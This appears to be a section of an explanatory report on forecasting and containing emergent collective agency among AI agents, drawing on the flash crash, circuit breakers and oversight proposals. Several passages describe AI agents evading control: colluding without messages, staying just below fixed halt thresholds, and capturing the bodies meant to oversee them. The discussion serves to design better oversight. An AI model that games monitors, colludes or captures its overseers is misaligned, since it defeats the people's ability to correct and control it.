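These methods describe groups that already exist, whereas a regulator would like to know what is coming. Some systems give a statistical warning before they change abruptly. Ecologists and physicists call it critical slowing down: as the forces that hold a system in place weaken, it takes longer to recover from small disturbances. Scheffer and colleagues (2009) reviewed the idea in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*. A simple model shows how it works:

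x(t+1) = a·x(t) + noise

Here x is the system's distance from its usual state, and a is the fraction of a disturbance that remains one step later. Once the fluctuations have settled into a steady pattern, their variance is the same at every step. It must therefore satisfy:

variance = a² × variance + noise variance

Rearranging gives:

variance = noise variance ÷ (1 − a²)

| a | Steps until half of a disturbance has gone | Variance, as a multiple of the noise variance |
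|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 0.7 | 1.9 | 1.96 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.26 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50.3 |

At a = 1 the system no longer returns to its usual state. An observer who sees larger and longer swings can therefore suspect that a control loop is failing, even without knowing how it works. If two pricing programs took 20 periods to recover from a forced price cut instead of the usual five to seven, their collusion might be close to collapse.

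There is no warning before a sudden shock, because the loop works normally until the shock arrives. For example, Bitcoin's block times before May 2021 could not have revealed that China was about to ban mining. Variance can also rise because the disturbances have grown. To rule this out, an observer can check the correlation between successive values, which equals a in this model and does not depend on the size of the disturbances.

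Short records also make estimates unreliable. When the true value of *a* is 0.5, an estimate from 20 observations is typically off by about 0.2, so an observer could easily mistake 0.5 for 0.7. Five years of quarterly figures on the AI industry would supply only 20 observations.

Some systems collapse without first becoming slower to recover from disturbances. Guttal and colleagues (2016) found in *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* that prices became more variable before stock market crashes, but recovery did not slow. A self-reinforcing loop, such as traders reacting to one another's sales, can produce a crash without any gradual loss of stability first.

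Critical slowing down is also a sign that an existing order is weakening. A new agent would have to hold some outcome steady, so its arrival might instead make swings smaller and recovery faster. These changes alone would be poor evidence of a new agent, since a well-run company also produces them.

### The same songs in eight worlds

Even a complete understanding of how people influence one another may not be enough to predict the outcome. *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) demonstrated this with an online experiment known as the Music Lab. More than 14,000 participants could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants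 in their world had downloaded each song. All the worlds started with the same songs and no downloads.

Popular songs became more popular in the worlds with social influence, and which songs became popular varied between worlds. Both effects were stronger when the site listed songs in order of downloads than when it scattered them over a grid. Quality still mattered. The songs that people liked best when they chose independently rarely did badly, and the least liked rarely did well, but the rest could rank almost anywhere. One song, "Lockdown" by 52metro, ranked 26th among independent listeners, first in one world with social influence and 40th in another.

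A model by the mathematician George Pólya shows how a simple rule can produce an unpredictable outcome. An urn contains one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The share of red balls eventually settles, but before the first draw every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely, so even someone who knows the rule perfectly cannot predict at that point where the share will settle.

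Prediction becomes possible once the process has started. If 70 of the first 100 draws are red, the final share of red has about a 95% chance of falling between 60% and 78%. Early observations of a new market or a new population of AI agents may therefore be more useful than a better theory, as long as the rules stay the same.

### What forecasters can expect to get right

Several of the cases allow useful forecasts of this limited kind. In the pricing simulations, programs with a memory and few rivals tended to keep prices high, so a regulator could use those two conditions to decide which markets to watch. Bitcoin's difficulty formula predicted the size of the 2021 cut in mining difficulty almost exactly, but it could not predict the date of the ban that led to the cut or the countries where the machines would go.

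After enough runs, Ashery and colleagues could tell which names their language models tended to agree on, but a single run could still turn out differently. Douglas's predictions about chatbot personas also concern types and conditions more than dates, and theories of accidents in complex technology are more useful for predicting which systems will fail than when.

Forecasts of agency itself are less advanced. Jørgensen and colleagues can rule out collective agency in special cases, but leave a general theory of when it will emerge to future work. Riedl's results suggest watching for one condition, that members take different roles while responding to a common target. Groups that showed more of both did better, but the evidence comes from a single game, and the prompt that encouraged both did not significantly raise the success rate.

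Repeated trials can partly make up for the missing theory. A developer can run the same team of AI agents hundreds of times, block its usual method in half the runs, and count how often the team finds another way to the same outcome. The count would estimate how likely the behaviour is, even if nobody could predict which runs would produce it. The estimate would be reliable for real use only if the trials included the people, customers and rival systems that the team would later deal with, because they would react to the team too.

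## Containing emergent agency

A regulator who cannot predict when a group will begin to act as an agent can still try to keep the group's behaviour within safe limits. In the 1950s W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), worked out that any regulator's ability to do this depends on how many different responses it has.

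### Too few responses

Suppose a factory faces eight possible disturbances, and its safety officer has two possible responses. Ashby's standard condition is that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. The officer has to use at least one response for four or more of the disturbances, and those will then have at least four different outcomes. No choice of responses can do better:

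fewest possible outcomes = disturbances ÷ responses

This is Ashby's law of requisite variety. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* adds a term for buffering, which absorbs disturbances without an active response, as thick walls do with changes in the weather. If buffering made the eight disturbances behave like four, two responses could be enough to reduce the outcomes to two.

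The law implies that many fast actors are hard to regulate. Ten trading programs that can each either buy or sell have 1,024 possible combinations of actions. If each combination had a different effect, a regulator with four responses would still face at least 256 outcomes. The regulator also needs to know which combination has occurred, so someone who can read 200 messages a day cannot tailor responses to AI agents that exchange thousands a minute.

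In practice the regulator's position is better than this, because many of the outcomes may be harmless. The standard condition also doesn't hold for some responses. Stopping all trading, for example, has much the same immediate result whatever started the trouble, so this one response can cover a thousand disturbances, though it also stops useful trades.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will have accidents however carefully people run them. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that operators do not expect and often cannot see. In a tightly coupled one, each step follows quickly from the last, leaving little time to correct a mistake. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so staff have time to fix a timetabling error. A nuclear power station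 is both complex and tightly coupled. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open while a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Perrow thought extra safety devices might not help, because they add further interactions.

Critics object that no observation could refute this theory. If a complex, tightly coupled plant runs for forty years without a serious accident, a defender can reply that the accident is still to come, or that the plant was less tightly coupled than it looked. Perrow placed industries on his two scales largely by judgement, so there is no independent measurement to settle the matter.

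Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats safety as a problem of control. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that accidents happen when the controls on a system fail to keep it within safe limits, which can happen even if every part works as intended. A controller can be a person, a program or a government agency. It acts on a process, receives feedback and relies on a model of how the process works. It can cause an accident by failing to act, taking a harmful action, acting at the wrong time, or stopping too soon or going on too long.

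An engineer can look for these faults before anything goes wrong by asking who controls what, what feedback they get and how late it arrives. The answers are specific enough for an inspection to prove them wrong, unlike Perrow's theory. The flash crash of 6 May 2010 is a good test case because the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed it almost second by second in their report, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*.

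### The flash crash

Share prices were already falling that afternoon because of bad economic news from Europe. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, an investment company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against further falls. An E-Mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. The press widely identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010).

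The company left the selling to a program whose target was 9% of the trading volume over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time", according to the official report quoted in Mother Jones (2010). High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells in fractions of a second, bought contracts and quickly resold them to one another. The selling raised the volume, which made the program sell faster, as Marron (2010) explains in *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash*.

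A simple model shows when such a loop gets out of hand. Let m be the number of trades that result, within a minute, from each contract the program sells:

volume this minute = ordinary volume + 0.09 × m × volume last minute

If m is 5, volume settles at about 1.8 times its ordinary level. If m is 12 or more, volume grows every minute until the program has nothing left to sell or somebody stops it.

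By 2:45 there were few other buyers. In 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about half the total, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Buy orders had shrunk from $6 billion at the start of the day to $58 million, according to official figures in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

At 2:45:28 the price dropped by 12.75 points, or more than 1%, in about half a second. This set off an automatic five-second pause in trading, as Duffy (2010) told the US Senate on behalf of CME Group, which owns the futures exchange. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. When trading resumed, the price rose by more than 40 points from about 1,056.5, according to CME Group.

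Individual securities also fell. About 14% dropped by 10% or more from their 2:40 prices, and some traded at a penny. These penny trades were possible because some firms had posted "stub quotes", offers at absurd prices that they never expected anyone to accept.

Leveson's questions give these answers for the afternoon:

| Controller | What it controlled | Feedback it used | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
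| The seller's program | Its own rate of selling | Trading volume, but not price | Up to a minute |
| High-frequency trading programs | Their own orders | Prices and other traders' orders | Fractions of a second |
| The futures exchange's automatic pause | All trading in the E-Mini | Sudden changes in price | About half a second |
| The market-wide circuit breaker | All US share trading | The Dow Jones share index | Never acted |
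| Traders in New York-listed shares | Their own orders | Public price quotes | 5 to 20 seconds or more for 1,665 securities |

ForexLive (2010) describes the last delay, which involved circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices fall by a set amount. The market-wide circuit breaker required a 10% fall in the Dow, which fell by about 9%. Even a 10% fall would not have halted trading, because the rule for falls of that size applied only until 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the large sale began. So the fastest controllers could change only their own orders, and the circuit breaker that could halt the whole share market had the wrong settings.

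### The dispute over the cause

CME Group objected to the attention on a single seller. In its response, reprinted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), it called the sale legitimate hedging. It said the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's trading, and less than 9% of trading while the program ran. Waddell & Reed said it was probably one of 250 firms trading the contract during the sell-off, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. In *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a CFTC commissioner concluded that there was "no one culprit".

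The percentages are weak evidence that the seller was not to blame. The 1.3% compares one afternoon's sale with a whole day of trading, and the program's share stayed below 9% because of its own target. In a self-reinforcing loop, a modest sale can also set off a much larger volume of trading. But Chilton's conclusion is reasonable, since the same program might have done little harm on a calm day. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders the following year.

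The exchange's software stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds, without needing to identify a culprit, and the price recovered. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with the recovery, though it has an interest in saying so. We can't know whether the price would have recovered anyway, but the recovery's timing matches the pause to the second, which makes the explanation plausible.

### Circuit breakers before and after 2010

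US exchanges first adopted circuit breakers in 1988, after the Dow had fallen by 22.6% in a single day. They set the thresholds in points instead of percentages, so as share prices rose, smaller percentage falls could halt trading. In October 1997 a fall of 350 points halted trading, although it was only 4.5%. Prices then fell another 200 points and reached a second threshold, which closed the market for the day. Many people thought afterwards that the short distance between the thresholds had encouraged selling. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker ("MWCB") Working Group* (2021), by a group of exchanges and industry advisers, covers this history.

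After the flash crash, regulators lowered the thresholds for market-wide trading halts from 10%, 20% and 30% to 7%, 13% and 20%, and based them on the S&P 500. Reaching either of the first two before 3:25 p.m. now halts trading for 15 minutes, and reaching the third closes the market for the day. Regulators also banned stub quotes and introduced limits for individual shares. According to Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), these limits keep each share's price within a band around its average over the previous five minutes.

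The new market-wide rules had their first real use in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread:

| Date | Trading halted | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The index fell further after every halt. A pause can interrupt selling that feeds on itself, but it can't remove the reason people wanted to sell. The Working Group still concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm, because prices became steadier once trading resumed. Its members were judging their own rules, but other research mostly supports their conclusion. *Circuit breakers and market quality* also found steadier prices and lower trading costs after the halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*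 found that prices swung more widely just after trading reopened, but that people bought more of the hardest-hit shares. Nobody can observe the same four days without the halts, so the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

In July 2021 the New York Stock Exchange proposed making the trial rules permanent (*Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing*, Federal Register, 2021). MIT Sloan reports that no fall has yet triggered the two higher thresholds.

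Futures exchanges also use gentler measures. In December 2018 CME imposed several ten-second pauses in which it accepted orders with a price limit but rejected orders to trade at any price (investingLive's *CME says it intervened to prevent 'even harder' falls on equity futures*, 2018). In Ashby's terms, such measures give a regulator more responses than letting all trading continue or stopping it.

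### Layers of protection for AI agents

Tomašev and colleagues expect general intelligence to arrive first in networks of AI agents. They want similar controls in the markets where agents trade and hand work to one another, and propose four layers: market rules, safety standards for each agent, continuous monitoring, and outside regulation.

The proposed circuit breakers would respond to warning signs such as a sudden rise in transactions or one group of agents taking over most of the computing power. The mildest response would slow down particular agents or charge them more per transaction. The strongest would pause all non-essential activity until investigators understood the problem. A small tax on every interaction could also discourage agents from flooding the network with requests.

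Safe agents may lose business if their checks make them slower and more expensive. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest safety certificates that customers would pay extra for. They also suggest that agents deposit a bond before taking on risky work and lose it if an independent judge finds them negligent. The judge would often have to be another AI system, because simple software cannot assess whether a complicated job was done well. That system would need protection from manipulation.

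Several layers of protection are much safer than one only if they fail for different reasons. If each of four layers independently missed 10% of dangerous events, just 1 event in 10,000 would get past them all. But if 5% of events could get past every layer, perhaps because all four relied on the same AI model, the figure would be at least 500 in 10,000.

### Public rules, identity and records

Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, build on this proposal. They argue that training each agent to behave well is not enough, because agents that pass every test alone can still drift into collusion when they interact. They propose a "governance graph", which sets out who may act, what others can observe, which actions carry a cost, and how to record and review the evidence. Monitors would apply rewards and penalties while the agents were working, so that keeping the rules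 paid better than breaking them. For a profit-seeking agent, that requires:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from breaking the rule

If collusion earns a firm an extra $40,000 a year and the penalty is $100,000, the chance of detection must be above 40% to deter it. That may be hard to achieve when programs collude without exchanging messages, as the pricing programs did.

A companion paper applies the framework to AI agents in a simulated market, where firms choose how much to produce and can raise prices by all producing less. Researchers who build such a market know how competitive firms would behave in it. A regulator has to estimate this and could mistake high costs for collusion, so success in the simulation would not show that the rules work in real markets.

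Penalties also require knowing whose agent did what. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every agent, including those created by other agents, an unforgeable identifier tied to a verified legal owner. Moltbook shows the need for this, because outsiders could post there as any agent.

Records would then connect each action to an identity. In the proposed log, every entry contains a short code calculated from the previous entry. If someone alters an old entry, the code calculated from it no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, so an inspector can detect the change. The inspector can't tell from the log whether an entry was true when the agent wrote it.

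Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures are not yet fully developed in practice. The White House accord commits AI companies to outside audits, but those cover each company's own controls. The nearest existing examples come mostly from elsewhere:

| Measure | What it would need | Closest example in use |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Live data from the whole network and authority to pause it | US share trading; on a single site, Moltbook's limits on new agents |
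| Verified identity | A shared register and checks on owners | Company registers |
| Tamper-evident records | A common format and protection for private data | Bitcoin's ledger |
| Bonds | A judge whom all sides trust | The coins people put at risk to help run Ethereum |
| Public rules and penalties | Breaches that monitors can detect, and penalties larger than the gains | Competition law |

### When the system adapts to its regulator

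A regulator that responds to a system becomes part of its feedback loops, and the participants may adapt to the regulator. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that halted share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% move and closed the market after 7%. Within four trading days, the market had hit each threshold twice and the authorities had suspended the rule. One explanation is a magnet effect, in which people rush to sell before a halt and so help cause it.

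The evidence for this effect in the United States is mixed. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices seemed to fall faster as they approached the threshold in March 2020. In response to such concerns, the Working Group cited two near misses. The index fell by 6.07% on 11 March without reaching the 7% threshold, and by 12.18% on 16 March without reaching the 13% threshold. *Circuit breakers and market quality* found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The American thresholds are also further apart than the Chinese ones were, so sellers have less reason to fear that a short halt will be followed by a market closure.

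AI agents could adapt more precisely than people. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to stay just below any fixed threshold, for example by spreading out their transactions, and recommend triggers that are hidden and keep changing. Suppose an agent earns $1 per transaction but loses $50 if its transactions in a minute reach a threshold and set off a halt. If it knows that the threshold is 100, it will make 99. If it knows only that the threshold is equally likely to be any number from 81 to 120, going from 80 to 81 earns another $1 but carries a 1 in 40 chance of losing $50, an average loss of $1.25, so the agent does best to stop at 80.

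A regulator of AI agents could combine hidden triggers with the public rules that Pierucci and colleagues want by publishing what is forbidden and what the penalties are, while keeping the exact triggers secret. Tax authorities do something similar when they publish the law but not how they choose which returns to audit. Outside inspectors would have to check that the triggers were fair.

The flash crash had no agent behind it, but a new agent might find another way to continue after each pause. If doing so harmed its own members, the regulator would at least have evidence of collective agency, which most cases so far have lacked.

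### Who controls the controller

A body able to stop every AI agent in an economy would itself be very powerful. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the network of agents, could capture this body and then disable its safeguards or turn them against others. They recommend several independent overseers with the authority to investigate and intervene.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) goes further by proposing that separate bodies write the rules, carry out the work and judge the results, as in a constitution with divided powers. Ruan works for a foundation that is developing a blockchain for this purpose. The paper illustrates the scheme with a design for international payments, but the design does not show whether the separation would hold under pressure.

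Dividing control among several bodies reduces the risk of capture if the bodies are independent. If each of five bodies has a 10% chance of falling under someone's control, the chance that at least three do is only 0.9%, so a rule that needs three votes is much safer than a single controller. Voting is also slower, which matters when an intervention is as urgent as the E-Mini pause, which had to begin within about half a second.

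Letting any one of the five bodies act alone would restore the speed, but there is a 41% chance that at least one of them is under someone's control. A sensible compromise would let each body order a pause of a few seconds, which does little damage if someone abuses it, and require a majority for anything longer.

The trading halts of March 2020 show that coordination takes time even when everyone agrees. The share exchanges stopped automatically, but CME halted futures by hand after hearing the announcement on a conference call. This took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts in the meantime, according to the Working Group. Overseers of AI agents would need to agree on their emergency rules in advance and let software carry out the first step.

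### What a halt can destroy

People often depend on the loop that a regulator wants to break. A halt in share trading protects some investors from selling in a panic, but it also prevents others from raising money they need that day. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, some users lost a tool or companion they relied on.

Halting one part of a system can also disturb the rest. On 24 August 2015 the most heavily traded US share fund opened 5.2% down and was 7.8% down by 9:35 a.m., according to the SEC (2015). Such funds hold many shares, and traders need the prices of those shares to judge what a fund is worth. An SEC memo reported that funds with more trading pauses also had wider gaps between buying and selling prices. The pauses may have widened the gaps by leaving traders without reliable prices, or the most disorderly funds may have set off more pauses.

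These drawbacks are a reason to start with the smallest measure that could work. The five-second pause in 2010 kept existing orders in place and let people add new ones, so the market could resume almost at once. AI agents would be harder to restart, because a paused agent may already have handed parts of its task to others. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want overseers to track all delegated work and have a safe procedure for resuming it.

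Overseers could also practise shutdowns. The operators of US share-price feeds test the market-wide circuit breaker four times a year, and the Working Group recommended requiring the most important trading firms to take part at least once. A hospital that relied on AI agents to order medicines would need similar drills, in which staff placed the orders while the agents were switched off.
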